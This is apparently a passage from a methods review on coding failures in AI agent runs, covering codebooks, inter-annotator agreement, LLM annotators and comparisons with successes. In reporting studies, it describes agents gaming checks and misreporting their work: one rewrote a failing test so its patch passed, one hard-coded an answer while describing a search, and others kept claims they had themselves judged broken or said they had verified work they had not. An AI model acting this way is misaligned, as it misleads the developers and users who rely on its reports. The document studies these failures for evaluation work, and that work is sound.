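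Counting all failures weights the runs very differently from counting only critical failures. The 44 Magentic-One runs contained 295 marked failures, an average of nearly seven each. In one run, the annotators marked 22. The web-browsing agent repeatedly failed to find information for a particular date, and then the coordinating agent, the Orchestrator, kept trying to get the answer by email. This run adds 22 to the count of all failures but no more than any other run to the count of critical failures.

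Another Magentic-One run shows the effect of the stopping rule. The agents needed to read some papers, but the web-browsing agent couldn't open them. Who&When, an earlier dataset of failed runs, lists this as the failure, at step 3. Barke and colleagues put the failure at step 33 because they judged that the Orchestrator had recovered from the browsing problem by switching to a file-reading agent. That agent then saved a paper in one folder and tried to read it from a path that didn't exist.

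Their label follows from their rule, but step 3 may still have been a cause. The file-reading agent was involved only because the browsing had failed. If the browsing agent had opened the papers, the run might have succeeded and step 33 might never have happened. A decisive step is usually defined as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the run into a success, so step 3 is still a candidate. The authors also call the critical failure "unrecoverable", but a single run can show only that the agents did not recover. The paper was on disk, so another attempt with the right path might have worked.

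The annotators in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* looked for where the error first entered, and in 37 of 88 runs they placed it before the step that Who&When marks. The AGENTRX annotators blamed a later step in their example because they looked for where recovery stopped. Since the two groups asked different questions, both may have read their runs correctly.

Some failures are easy to miss because they are not an agent's mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used a text search to show that 45 per cent of the failures of hand-built systems in Who&When ended when the model provider's content filter crashed the run. The surrounding software then gave a final answer that no agent had written. MAST has no code for this, but AGENTRX has a category for blocked runs, which its annotators used in 20.5 per cent of their Magentic-One sample, also drawn from Who&When. The figure may be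 lower partly because the annotators did not always treat the block as critical. In one run a filter intervened at step 51, but they blamed an earlier step where the Orchestrator had wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded.

### Failure modes in software repair

The SymPy case comes from a study of three tools that repair reported bugs in real software. Two are agents that choose their own next step, and the third, Agentless, follows a fixed sequence. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two annotators first built a codebook from 50 runs of one agent. Four annotators then coded 150 failed cases, two to a case. They recorded one or more failure modes, the step or steps where the critical failure emerged, and what they took to be its causes and effects. The work took about 720 person-hours, compared with 62.5 for the 170 AGENTRX runs.

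The annotators recorded 342 failures in 25 subcategories, which cover finding the fault, repairing it, and testing and revising the repair. One subcategory, "validation retreat", is only visible in a full trajectory. For example, after its patch to the web framework Django failed a test, the agent rewrote the test, arguing that the new version would "better match real Django usage".

The two types of tool tended to fail at different stages. Just over half of Agentless's failed cases contained an error in finding the fault, while about half of the two agents' failed cases contained an error in testing and revising. This is partly because Agentless has no stage of repeated testing and revision. For OpenHands, one of the agents, errors in testing and revising rose from 27 per cent on easy tasks to 64 per cent on hard ones, though only 20 of the 150 cases were hard.

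Liu and colleagues attribute about 65 per cent of failures to flawed reasoning, 25 per cent to missing knowledge and 10 per cent to trouble with the environment, based on annotators' judgements from reading the runs. Sometimes they only restate the code as its cause. For example, they explain "non-progressive iteration", in which an agent keeps making nearly the same edit, by saying that the agent is stuck in a repetitive loop.

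In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) instead compared failed runs with successful ones on the same bug. They selected bugs that only one of three agents had fixed. They divided each run into diagnosis, reproduction of the bug, planning, implementation and verification, and looked for the point where the attempts diverged. In one case, Pylint, a program that checks Python code, was searching folders it had been told to ignore. All three agents understood the problem, but Prometheus reached a limit before it had written a patch. OpenHands gave the function that collects files access to the user's settings. SWE-agent left that function unchanged, and its first edit made Pylint ignore every file.

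The successful run gives the coder something to compare each step of the failed run with. But the agents differed in their software and models as well as in this edit, so the divergence is a good place to look for a cause but does not prove one. In the same study, failed patches still changed the right files in 72 to 81 per cent of cases, which suggests that these agents more often failed after finding the right file.

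### Checking the report against the run

A research agent can make mistakes that don't show in its final report. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks based on published papers, covering every step from forming a hypothesis to writing and reviewing a report. Eight combinations of model and software produced 800 runs. Experts compared the reports with the logs, code and data files and identified 45 failure patterns, each with a stage where it appears and a supposed root cause. An AI judge that could open the files and run code then used these patterns to label all 800 runs, assigning 12,712 labels, about 16 per run.

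In one run, the agent had to search for the best way to set up a quantum error-correcting code. The program it submitted contained a real search, but by default it skipped the search and returned a stored answer. A coder would notice this only by tracing which part of the program ran. In 72.1 per cent of runs, the judge found code that departed from the method the agent described. This is a percentage of runs, unlike the percentages in the MAST table.

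The most common pattern, at 82.5 per cent, was that the agent found a serious flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion anyway. In one run, the agent claimed that a simple forecasting model had beaten a neural network by 22.4 per cent. In its own review, it called the network "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "uninterpretable". It still left the claim in the abstract, although retraining the network would have been easy.

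Fei and colleagues trace most of the failures to the lack of a "metacognitive loop", the ability to check one's work and act on the result. The label shows only that the run contains both the criticism and the unrevised conclusion. The setup could explain some of the cases, because the self-review was the last of six stages, the software didn't force the agent to revise afterwards, and every run had a fixed budget of time and text. Fei and colleagues also treat labels in this group as less certain than the others, because assigning them takes more judgement than spotting a mismatch between two files.

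These coders did not look for a single decisive step. 70 of the tasks had no target score, so a "failure" is a flaw in how the agent worked, whether or not its conclusion was right.

### Four accounts of the shop run

The shop agent picked the wrong date column on line 3, dismissed the conflicting figure on line 6 and claimed on line 7 to have verified its count. Coders using the four main procedures might record the following.

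| Procedure | Likely record |
|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | No or incomplete verification, for the run as a whole |
| Barke and colleagues | Failures on lines 3, 6 and 7, with line 3 as the critical one |
| Liu and colleagues | A wrong choice of data and a misread warning, with line 3 or line 6 as the critical step |
| Fei and colleagues | A reported check that is missing from the log, and a conflict noticed but not resolved |

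A developer with the first record would probably add a check before the final answer, and one with the second would work on how the agent chooses between columns. Both records describe the run accurately, so to choose between the fixes, the developer needs to know which one would have led the agent to 389.

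## Agreement between coders and coding by language models

Coders would label the shop run differently if they followed different procedures, and they may disagree even when they follow the same one. Studies usually report their agreement as a single number. For MAST, Cemri and colleagues reported a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.88, close to the maximum of 1.

The 0.88 figure comes from three rounds in which three annotators labelled five trajectories per round and revised the definitions, with about ten hours of discussion in total. It is an average for the final rounds, so it covers at most 15 trajectories, all from the collection used to develop the codes.

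The number shows that three people could apply the definitions in the same way after arguing over them for hours. A stranger with only the published codebook might do worse. The team came closer to testing this in a further round, when they applied the unchanged definitions to two systems they had not used to develop the codes. Kappa was 0.79. The paper's introduction seems to present this figure as a language model's agreement with people, but section 3.4 describes a round of human coding. Three experts coded a total of 21 trajectories across these exercises, so this round probably had only about six.

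### Why the figures differ

Three studies from 2026 asked coders for other kinds of judgement. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed agent runs for which annotators named the responsible component and the decisive step. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of coders, even if some of them skip some cases:

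alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents puzzles in which each agent saw only part of the information. Four experts read 100 of the conversations without knowing the scores. They marked whether every claim came from information the agents had, whether either agent asked the other a specific question, whether the agents combined their information before deciding, and whether the second agent recalculated the answer.

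*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents Act-ONOMY, a codebook for everything agents do, not only their failures. Its 10 actions, such as planning, divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 narrow categories. Two of the researchers first tested it on sentences about agents from research papers, and a later test used passages from real trajectories.

| Study | What the coders decided | Conditions | Agreement |
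|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Which of 14 failure modes occur in a run | After discussion and revised definitions | 0.88 |
| | The same, for two new systems | Definitions unchanged | 0.79 |
| Chen and colleagues | Responsible component; decisive step | First round, before discussion | 0.72; 0.64 |
| Sun and colleagues | Whether each of four behaviours occurs | Shared written guideline | 0.40 to 0.69 |
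| Gao and colleagues | Action; sub-action, for 15 sentences | Before discussing them | 0.53; 0.48 |
| | The same, for 20 new sentences | After discussion and new rules | 0.87; 0.72 |
| | Action; sub-action; narrow category, for 90 passages | Real trajectories | 0.81; 0.44; 0.27 |

Discussion between coders explains part of the spread in agreement. The two Act-ONOMY coders spent about an hour and a half discussing ambiguous definitions and wrote rules for the boundaries between codes. Their kappa for actions then rose from 0.53 to 0.87 on sentences they had not seen before. The samples were small (15 and 20 sentences), but the size of the rise suggests that much of the gap between MAST and TraceElephant could come from when each team measured agreement. The TraceElephant annotators later discussed their doubtful cases until they were unanimous, so agreement measured after that would necessarily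 have been perfect.

TraceElephant annotators also had a harder question to answer than MAST annotators. MAST annotators only had to agree that a failure mode appears somewhere in a run, so they agreed even if one saw a poor check at step 10 and another saw one at step 40. TraceElephant annotators had to pick the same step out of dozens. TraceElephant defined this step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, but an agent whose job is to check others takes the blame if it misses an error it should have caught. To apply this definition, an annotator has to judge what the agents could still have done, which the text doesn't show. An alpha of 0.64 seems fairly high for such a question, although TraceElephant doesn't report how many runs more than one person coded in the first round.

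In the collaboration study, coders agreed least on whether every claim had a source. A coder has to check each value in a long conversation, and a single invented value changes the answer. They agreed most on whether the agents had combined their information, which usually appears as an explicit message.

In Act-ONOMY, agreement between coders falls steeply as the codes become narrower. Two people chose the same action for 86 per cent of the passages but the same narrow category for only 30 per cent. Gao and colleagues conclude that the top level is good enough for comparing agents in the settings they sampled, but that diagnosis with the finer codes needs more validation. This is a problem for anyone studying failures, because "recognised that it could not run the test and submitted anyway" is much more useful to a developer than "a problem with evaluating".

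### Building and checking an LLM annotator

People can't read 1,642 trajectories at MAST's level of detail, so Cemri and colleagues used an LLM annotator, a language model that applies the codebook. They gave OpenAI's o1 a trajectory and the definitions of the 14 failure modes, and asked which ones occurred. They compared its answers with the experts' labels on trajectories they had set aside. Kappa was 0.58, and rose to 0.77 after they added examples from human-coded trajectories to the prompt.

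With the examples, o1 gave the same answer as the experts in 94 per cent of decisions, where each decision is whether one failure mode occurs in one trajectory. This figure is high partly because most failure modes are absent from most trajectories. An accuracy of 0.94 and a kappa of 0.77 imply a chance agreement of about 0.74, which means the experts marked a failure mode as present in roughly 15 per cent of decisions. An annotator that never marked any would therefore have been right about 85 per cent of the time. o1 found 77 per cent of the labels the experts had assigned, and the experts disagreed with about one in six of the labels it assigned.

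Such errors matter most for rare codes. The same figures imply that when the experts had not marked a failure mode, o1 marked it about 3 per cent of the time. If its error rates were the same for a code that applies to 20 of 1,000 runs, o1 would find about 15 of the 20 and wrongly mark nearly 30 others, so most of its labels for that code would be wrong. Information withholding, the rarest failure mode in MAST, could have this problem. The test set was also small, since it came from the 21 trajectories the experts had coded.

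Sun and colleagues compared their LLM judge with the majority vote of the four experts and got a kappa of 0.51 to 0.73, depending on the behaviour. For whether every claim had a source, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the majority, but only 0.40 among the experts. This difference doesn't show that the model codes better than a person, because a majority vote evens out individual quirks, so almost any careful coder would agree with it more than with a single expert. A fairer test would compare each expert with the majority of the other three.

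Models have much more trouble naming the decisive step. Chen and colleagues built an agent on GPT-4o that could look through the full TraceElephant records and was given the right answer or the test results. It named the same component as the annotators in 65.9 per cent of runs and the same step in 30.3 per cent. When the researchers removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy on the step fell to 17 per cent. A current model would probably do better, but no coder can recover information that was never in the log. The same researchers examined the 184 failures in the older Who&When dataset, which records only what agents wrote, and judged that for at least 21 per cent of them, developers could not reliably say what went wrong.

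Another common check is whether several models give the same labels. Gao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro apply Act-ONOMY's 120 narrow categories, and agreement among the three was 0.65 to 0.68. Agreement between a model and a human coder was only 0.27 to 0.33, about the same as between two humans. These figures are not directly comparable, because the samples were different and the comparison among models included only passages that all three had picked out, which leaves out some of the harder cases. Agreement among the three models is also weaker evidence than agreement among three independent coders would be, because the models followed the same protocol and probably learned from much of the same text.

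Researchers can now do this kind of coding with ready-made tools. In Docent, from the non-profit lab Transluce, a user describes a behaviour in ordinary words, and a language model finds matching passages across a set of transcripts and groups them. Inspect Scout, a companion to the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, runs "scanners" over transcripts. A scanner can be a question for a language model or a simple text pattern, and users can compare its results with transcripts they have labelled by hand. A text pattern is enough to find runs that a content filter crashed, but a person or a language model has to read the transcript to find a dismissed warning.

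### Models that write the codebook

In these examples people wrote most of the codes, or at least approved them, and models applied them. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, handed over the writing as well. Their system, AutoTraceGT, divides the work of grounded theory among four language-model agents:

- The open coder reads one trajectory in chunks and keeps a memo as it goes. For each incident it records a code of two to five words, the steps involved and a short quotation. For lines 5 and 6 of the shop run, the code might be "dismisses conflicting source".
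- The axial coder takes a batch of coded trajectories, groups the codes into categories and proposes relations between them.
- The manager compares the new categories with the codebook so far. It can add, merge, split or flag them, and it merges whenever it finds a compatible category.
- The theoretical coder works from the finished codebook and its revision history. It chooses a core category and writes an account of how the others relate to it.

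The first three agents work through new batches until the manager has added fewer categories than a set threshold in two consecutive rounds. This rule lets a program check for saturation, but the stopping point depends on the manager as well as the data. A manager that merges readily will add few categories and stop early, even if it has lumped different behaviours together. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is not identical to saturation in the original sense.

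AutoTraceGT was run on more than 7,500 trajectories from six sources. Experts in an earlier study had coded about 500 trajectories from each of three of these sources, and the automated codebooks covered 74 to 91 per cent of the experts' failure types. Coverage of individual runs varied more. Some category in the codebook matched the expert's written explanation in 88 per cent of runs from WebShop, a simulated online shop, but in only 58 per cent of runs from GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. GPT-5 decided whether differently worded descriptions matched, which is itself a coding judgement. The percentages for failure types are hard to check because they don't correspond to whole numbers of the types listed in the paper. For WebShop, for example, the paper lists 10 types and reports coverage of 90.9 per cent.

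AutoTraceGT also produced categories that the experts' list lacked. In some GAIA runs, agents announced a change of plan and then never carried it out. The experts had assigned each failure to one part of the agent, such as planning or action, so they had no label for a gap between planning and action. MAST's existing category "reasoning-action mismatch" would already cover this behaviour, however. Codebooks from different models resembled one another more when they came from the same data, so the categories reflect the trajectories to some extent. Lu and colleagues still warn that current models may share blind spots, and advise treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

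One way to reduce blind spots is to use models from different companies. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) studied agents that search the web and write long reports. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote an analysis of what had gone wrong in each run and then coded it. A program picked out pairs of codes with similar meanings, and a model decided whether to merge them, which left 51 codes. Over three further rounds, three human experts coded samples of up to 54 runs and discussed their differences, and the team ended up with 14 categories. The team then coded 36 runs from two other agents and needed no new categories.

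Two choices limit how much the five models could add. Their prompts included starter codes, some based on MAST, so overlap with MAST is not independent confirmation. The team also discarded codes that appeared too rarely. This removes noise but may also remove failures that only one model noticed, which were the reason for using five.

Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *PetriBench*, had the advantage of tasks with exact answers. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules, and the models had to answer questions such as whether the net can ever get stuck. The authors sampled 2,960 wrong answers from 36 model configurations, choosing short, medium and long traces. For each one, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol described the earliest point at which the reasoning failed. It had no list of categories, but it could check claims with a solver, a program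 that works out what a net can do. A second agent turned the descriptions into detailed failure modes, without seeing which model had produced each failure, and a person reduced these to five:

- misreading or misapplying the net's rules
- failing to explore a behaviour that matters for the answer
- drawing an invalid conclusion from correct facts
- counting or comparing results wrongly
- reporting a different answer from the one the reasoning supports

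A fresh agent then labelled all 2,960 cases again without seeing the earlier labels. Koussios and colleagues report no agreement figure and say that people could not check every label at this scale. They defend the labels' validity by noting that the "invalid conclusion" label never appeared in two kinds of task that don't call for such conclusions. This rules out random labelling, but the test is fairly easy because an annotator could exclude that category from the question alone. It doesn't show that the annotator can tell a misread rule from an incomplete search, which is harder and matters more for the results. GPT-5.6 Sol also did all of the coding assigned to a model, so a misreading in the first diagnosis could easily recur in the last.

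### When the order of the rules decides the label

Anyone who gives each failure a single label needs a rule for cases where several labels fit. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, shows how much can depend on that rule. The study tested three small models on tool-use tasks, mostly with Polish prompts, after compressing the models to different degrees. A checking program attached tags to each failed run, such as "wrong final answer" or "wrong tool order". A second program then went through these rules and stopped at the first that applied:

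1. If the final answer is wrong, the failure is an arithmetic error (or a rounding problem, if the answer is very close).
2. If the output has the wrong format, it is a protocol error.
3. If the final answer is missing or the agent called the wrong tools, it is "tool fixation".

For a model called PLLuM, the program classed 130 of 140 failures as arithmetic errors. But 90 of the runs had tags for both a wrong answer and tool fixation, and only 39 matched exactly one rule. Reversing the order of the rules would relabel the other 101, and most failures would then count as tool fixation. The order could therefore affect whether a developer who saw only one set of labels worked on the model's arithmetic or its tool calls.

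A program labelled these runs using fixed rules that leave no room for judgement. Prejzner wrote the program again from its description and got exactly the same counts, but the main result for PLLuM still depends on the order of the rules. Prejzner therefore describes PLLuM's failures using counts of all the tags.

One mistake can also produce several tags. The model Bielik-Minitron-7B often wrote the name of a tool in the wrong field. The software rejected the command, which led to a protocol tag, and the tool never ran, which led to a tool-fixation tag. Here the label assigned by the rules happened to match the cause, but Prejzner could confirm this only by looking at the raw output.

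Labelling the earliest failure, as PetriBench does, is easier to defend than using an arbitrary order, but it is still a convention.

### Is agreement the right standard?

Agreement matters most when researchers want to count something or test it. Suppose a code truly applies to 60 per cent of failures and 30 per cent of successes. A coder who catches 77 per cent of the real cases and wrongly marks 10 per cent of the others will report the code in about 50 per cent of failures and 30 per cent of successes. Labelling errors have removed a third of the difference, and in a small sample the rest might be hard to tell from chance. Disagreement also affects experiments, because two researchers who pick different decisive steps in the same run will edit different passages and test different explanations.

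Coders can also agree and all be wrong. On line 7 of the shop run, the agent writes that it has verified the count, and every coder would probably mark the check as missing from the run. If the agent had in fact recounted the orders in reasoning that the provider withholds, they would all have made the same mistake, and kappa would be 1. Discussion can make this worse, since a confident coder may talk the others into a misreading. Adding coders doesn't help if they have the same log and codebook. It is better to check the codes against something outside the text, such as the solver in PetriBench or the result of running a program.

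Braun and Clarke reject agreement scores because the scores are based on the assumption that there is one correct coding to find. They treat the analyst's own perspective as a resource, so two good analysts may read the same text differently. Their argument is persuasive when the aim is to find new ideas. If one coder in three notices that agents dismiss conflicting evidence mainly when they already have a result, the idea is worth following up, even though the other two missed it and it would count only as disagreement in a kappa score.

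The objection is weaker for a claim such as "incorrect verification makes up 9.1 per cent of failure labels". If the percentage depends on who did the coding, a developer can't use it to decide what to fix first. A team can accommodate both views by having its readers code freely and separately at first, then measuring agreement once there is a codebook. It should also keep the labels readers assigned before any discussion, because when careful readers disagree about a run, its text may support more than one explanation.

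## Comparing coded failures with successes and with benchmark scores

A developer who gives the shop agent 200 counting tasks might find that it passes 140, or 70 per cent. Anyone with the same tasks and grading program can repeat the measurement and compare the result with that of a new version, which might pass 156, or 78 per cent. But if the new version chooses date columns better and also dismisses more warnings, the pass rate shows only the net effect of the two changes.

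Codes would separate the two changes, but coders usually read tens or hundreds of runs and rarely draw them at random. Majgaonkar and colleagues, for example, kept only bugs that one agent out of three had fixed. Choosing runs this way helps find new kinds of failure, but the percentage of runs given each code may not hold for an agent's everyday work. Teams also can't compare these percentages if their codebooks differ, though they can compare pass rates on the same benchmark.

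### Weak work that passes the tests

A pass rate also counts all successes equally. *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's tests. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for poor work among the passes. They collected 1,815 runs in which the agent OpenHands, using one of eight models, tried to fix one of 47 bugs. 1,136 of the runs passed.

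For each bug, several passing runs were merged into a map of steps that had led to a fix, always leaving out the run being scored. A program labelled each step of a run as exploring, editing, testing or bookkeeping, and gave the run a score out of 100. Runs scored higher if they shared more steps with the map and moved in an orderly way from exploring to editing to testing. A passing run that scored below 47 counted as a "lucky pass". There were 122 of these, or 10.7 per cent of all passes.

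The program sorted the lucky passes into five types:

- 42 reached a working fix through repeated, disorganised attempts.
- 41 seemed to contain only part of the fix, which the tests were too narrow to catch.
- 19 were at most eight steps long and included no testing.
- 15 took a valid approach that was missing from the map.
- 5 explored far more than they needed to. In one, GPT-4.1 had fixed and tested a bug in Django by step 43 but went on looking through folders until step 100.

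Without the 15 valid but unusual solutions, the share of passes that were lucky falls to 9.4 per cent. This share varies widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 87.9 per cent of its runs, and 0.5 per cent of those passes were lucky. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3 per cent, and 18.7 per cent of those passes were lucky. About half of Claude Opus 4.6's lucky passes were short runs without a test, so its developer might want to improve the model's testing habits. The pass rate alone doesn't show that need.

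Calling a run "lucky" suggests that another attempt would probably fail, but a low score shows only that the run was unlike other successful runs or poorly ordered. Rerunning the same model on the same bug would test this. The cut-off of 47 is also partly a convention, and rebuilding the maps under stricter rules gave a share of 8.3 per cent.

One bug, in the web library Requests, accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes. Two of the passing runs for this bug reportedly include no edit to the source code. An agent can't normally fix a bug without changing the code, so either the program missed an edit or the tests passed for another reason. Someone would have to read the logs to find out which.

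### Why failures need a comparison

Sahoo and colleagues also counted "blind retries", a wasteful behaviour in which an agent repeats an action without working out why it failed. These appeared in 44.9 per cent of failures and 46.0 per cent of passes, so, like the faulty checks in successful multi-agent runs, they are common in both failed and successful runs. Someone who had coded only the failures might well have blamed the retries.

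Recording only whether a behaviour occurred may also be too crude. When blind retries occurred, they wasted an average of 7.7 steps in failed runs and 5.6 in passing ones, so a code for prolonged retrying might separate the groups better. Agents did go round in cycles in more of the failed runs (44.5 per cent) than the passing ones (33.6 per cent). But the failed runs probably include more attempts at hard bugs, which may make agents go round in cycles whether or not the cycles contribute to failure.

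An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Coders read 100 failures and 100 successes and find "explains a conflict away unchecked" in 60 of the failures and 30 of the successes. When they split the tasks by difficulty, the code appears in 56 of 80 failures and 14 of 20 successes on hard tasks. On easy tasks, it appears in 4 of 20 failures and 16 of 80 successes.

| Tasks | Failures among runs with the code | Failures among runs without it |
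|---|---|---|
| All | 60 of 90 (67%) | 40 of 110 (36%) |
| Hard | 56 of 70 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Easy | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |

Across all tasks, runs with the code fail almost twice as often as runs without it. Within each level of difficulty, runs with and without the code fail at the same rate. The overall gap comes from difficulty, which is a confounder, meaning a third factor that affects both the pattern and the outcome.

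Researchers often summarise such tables with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (failures with the code / successes with the code) / (failures without the code / successes without the code)

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. The odds ratio is (60/30) / (40/70) = 3.5 for all tasks together, but (56/14) / (24/6) = 1 for hard tasks and (4/16) / (16/64) = 1 for easy tasks.

The odds ratio is useful because it doesn't depend on the proportion of failures in the sample, and coders often pick equal numbers of failures and successes from an agent that mostly succeeds. If the agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time, 100 failures come with 900 successes, and the code would appear in about 270 of those successes. Runs with the code would then fail 18 per cent of the time and runs without it 6 per cent, far below the 67 and 36 per cent in the table, but the odds ratio would still be 3.5.

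Small samples also make the difference between failures and successes less certain. With 100 runs in each group, the 30-point difference in how often the code appears has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 17 to 43 points. With 20 runs in each group, and the code in 12 failures and 6 successes, the interval is about 1 to 59 points. Many hand-coded comparisons have closer to 20 runs per group than 100.

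Sorting tasks into two levels of difficulty is also a coarse correction, since hard tasks still vary in difficulty. Comparing several attempts at the same task is better. Researchers should be careful about adjusting for anything that happens during the run, such as its length. If dismissing a warning makes an agent stop early with a wrong answer, comparing only runs of equal length would miss part of the harm.

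### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

A satisfiability problem lists conditions on true-or-false variables and asks whether any way of setting the variables meets them all. For the conditions "A or B" and "not A or B", making B true meets both. A solver program can check each answer. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) gave such problems to five open-weight models. They looked for levels of difficulty at which each model got between 30 and 90 per cent right, so that they could compare traces from both right and wrong answers. A text-matching program labelled every sentence as planning, assigning values, verifying, backtracking, giving the final answer or something else.

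Sourav and Balwani's main comparison has 105 pairs of traces. In each pair, Llama3-8B got a problem wrong and Qwen3-14B got the same problem right with the same prompt, so the problem's difficulty can't explain the difference. The wrong traces were shorter and had a larger share of sentences devoted to verification. The answer began 77 per cent of the way through the wrong traces, compared with 90 per cent for the correct ones. Both groups covered about the same number of the problem's conditions. Sourav and Balwani named the pattern "premature verification collapse", meaning that the model settles into repetitive checking before it has explored enough.

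The two traces in each pair are matched by problem but come from different models, which is another confounder. The paper's supplement has 97 pairs in which Llama3-8B wrote both the wrong trace and the right one.

| Measure | Llama3-8B wrong | Qwen3-14B right | Llama3-8B wrong | Llama3-8B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 105 | | 97 | |
| Sentences | 40 | 60 | 41 | 41 |
| Share spent verifying | 61% | 49% | 60% | 63% |
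| Share spent backtracking | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Rate of returning to recent patterns | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Variety in what follows each role (entropy) | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Right and wrong traces from the same model barely differ in length and variety, and the wrong ones contain slightly less verification. Most of the "collapse" therefore seems to be a difference between how Llama and Qwen write. Only backtracking was consistently more common in wrong traces, both for Llama3-8B and for the two other models whose own right and wrong traces were compared. Even this may be a symptom of failure, since a model has more reason to backtrack when its attempt is going badly. The paper describes the collapse as a recurring pattern that depends on the model, and notes that any errors made by the text-matching program carry over into the sentence labels.

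They also tried to use the features as an early warning. On held-out problems, their detector flagged 80.2 per cent of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the answer, with a median lead of 23 sentences. For Llama3-70B it flagged 35.7 per cent, with a median lead of zero. These figures don't show how many correct traces the detector flagged at the same setting, so they lack a comparison with successes, as does a study that codes only failures. Sourav and Balwani acknowledge that using the detector would require knowing its false-positive rate and comparing it with simpler signals such as length.

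When no assignment could meet all the conditions, Llama3-70B usually claimed that one did. Its wrong traces contained more checking of candidate assignments and less searching for contradictions. The model corrected 44 of 52 of these errors when rerun with a prompt to split the problem into cases and look for a contradiction in each, and 6 when simply asked to try again.

This supports the diagnosis less strongly than it appears to, because the successful prompt also told the model that the formula "may be UNSAT", meaning impossible to satisfy, and asked it to try to prove so. The authors used this prompt only on unsatisfiable formulas and graded the answer without checking the proof, so a model that answered "UNSAT" just because of the hint would have scored as well. Giving the same prompt with satisfiable formulas would show how often the model now wrongly calls them unsatisfiable. The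 authors note that the repair relied on knowing the right answers and that the two prompts differed in length and detail.

### Late guesses in mathematics

The timing of a step may be more informative than its frequency. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, divided DeepSeek-R1's traces on competition maths problems into paragraphs and gave each paragraph one or more of 17 labels. One label, hypothesis generation, covers guesses based on limited evidence, such as "Perhaps u is real". These guesses came on average 35 per cent of the way through correct traces and 47 per cent of the way through incorrect ones. The model also recalled similar problems later in incorrect traces, at 48 per cent compared with 40 per cent in correct ones.

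In one failed trace, the model recalls a formula for counting Sudoku grids at step 244, notes that it comes from a different problem, and writes "Let's accept this for now". Eight steps later it cites the time it has spent and settles on a wrong answer. This late guess could have caused the failure. But Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may also have guessed because nothing else had worked, which would make the guess a sign of a failure already under way.

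The comparison doesn't match traces by problem, so difficulty could also explain part of the gap. About 70 per cent of the 173 incorrect traces come from past papers of AIME, a hard American competition, compared with 45 per cent of the 1,788 correct ones. A check of how each label's frequency varied with difficulty and length found that guesses were more common on harder problems and in longer traces, which makes difficulty a more plausible confounder. Ruling it out would require comparing the timing of guesses in right and wrong answers to the same problems.

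The pattern of later guesses in incorrect traces recurred in 966 traces on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, where guesses came 24 per cent of the way through correct traces and 35 per cent of the way through incorrect ones. It did not appear in MiniMax-M2, a newer model, even though the sample included 118 of its incorrect traces. A monitor that used late guessing as a warning sign would therefore need retesting on each new model.

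People labelled 9,841 of the 277,534 paragraphs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the rest. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.81 overall but 0.59 when every category counted equally, because it did worse on rare categories. The human coders started from the automated system's labels and corrected them where necessary, which probably raised the agreement.

The paper also checked its main findings about frequency against the human-coded traces. In the model-coded traces, hypothesis generation was 4.1 percentage points more frequent in incorrect traces than in correct ones. In the human-coded traces, the interval for this difference ran from 4.8 points more frequent in incorrect traces to 1.8 points less frequent. The two results are compatible, but with only 30 human-coded traces, the interval also includes no difference.

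The paper also compared the checks that models make after reaching an answer. DeepSeek-R1's checks corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the format, while QwQ's corrected none and made three right answers wrong. The models were then given 62 failed corrections and asked to look for the cause of the error and change strategy, with examples of how to do this. They corrected 43. The paper doesn't report how many they would have corrected if simply told to try again.

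### Hedging about classroom talk

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, by Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, tested whether words such as "might" and "could", which readers often take as signs that a model is unsure, go with errors. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet coded what teachers said in maths lessons, using six codes for "talk moves", such as pressing a student for reasons or restating what a student has said. The models also wrote a short explanation for each talk move they assigned. The researchers compared the resulting 30,300 labels with labels from trained mathematics educators.

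Several classifiers were trained to predict from the words of an explanation whether its label was right. The best one was correct for 81.1 per cent of the labels set aside for testing, with an F1 score of 0.83. (F1 combines the share of predicted cases that are real with the share of real cases found.) The reported figures imply that about 54 per cent of the models' labels were right, and that the classifier caught about three-quarters of the wrong ones. Predicting "right" every time would give an F1 of about 0.70, so the classifier does improve on that baseline, but by less than 0.83 alone might suggest.

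According to the paper's summary, faulty explanations were five times more likely to hedge and twice as likely to contain words such as "think" or "realize". The body of the paper reports that both differences were statistically significant but doesn't give the frequencies. It does give them for causal words such as "because", which appeared 0.18 times per 100 words in explanations of right labels and 0.12 times in explanations of wrong ones. For explanations of 22 words, a typical length for one of the talk moves, that is about one causal word in every 25 explanations of right labels and one in every 38 of wrong labels. A difference this small can be reliable over thousands of labels and still be almost useless for judging whether a single label is right.

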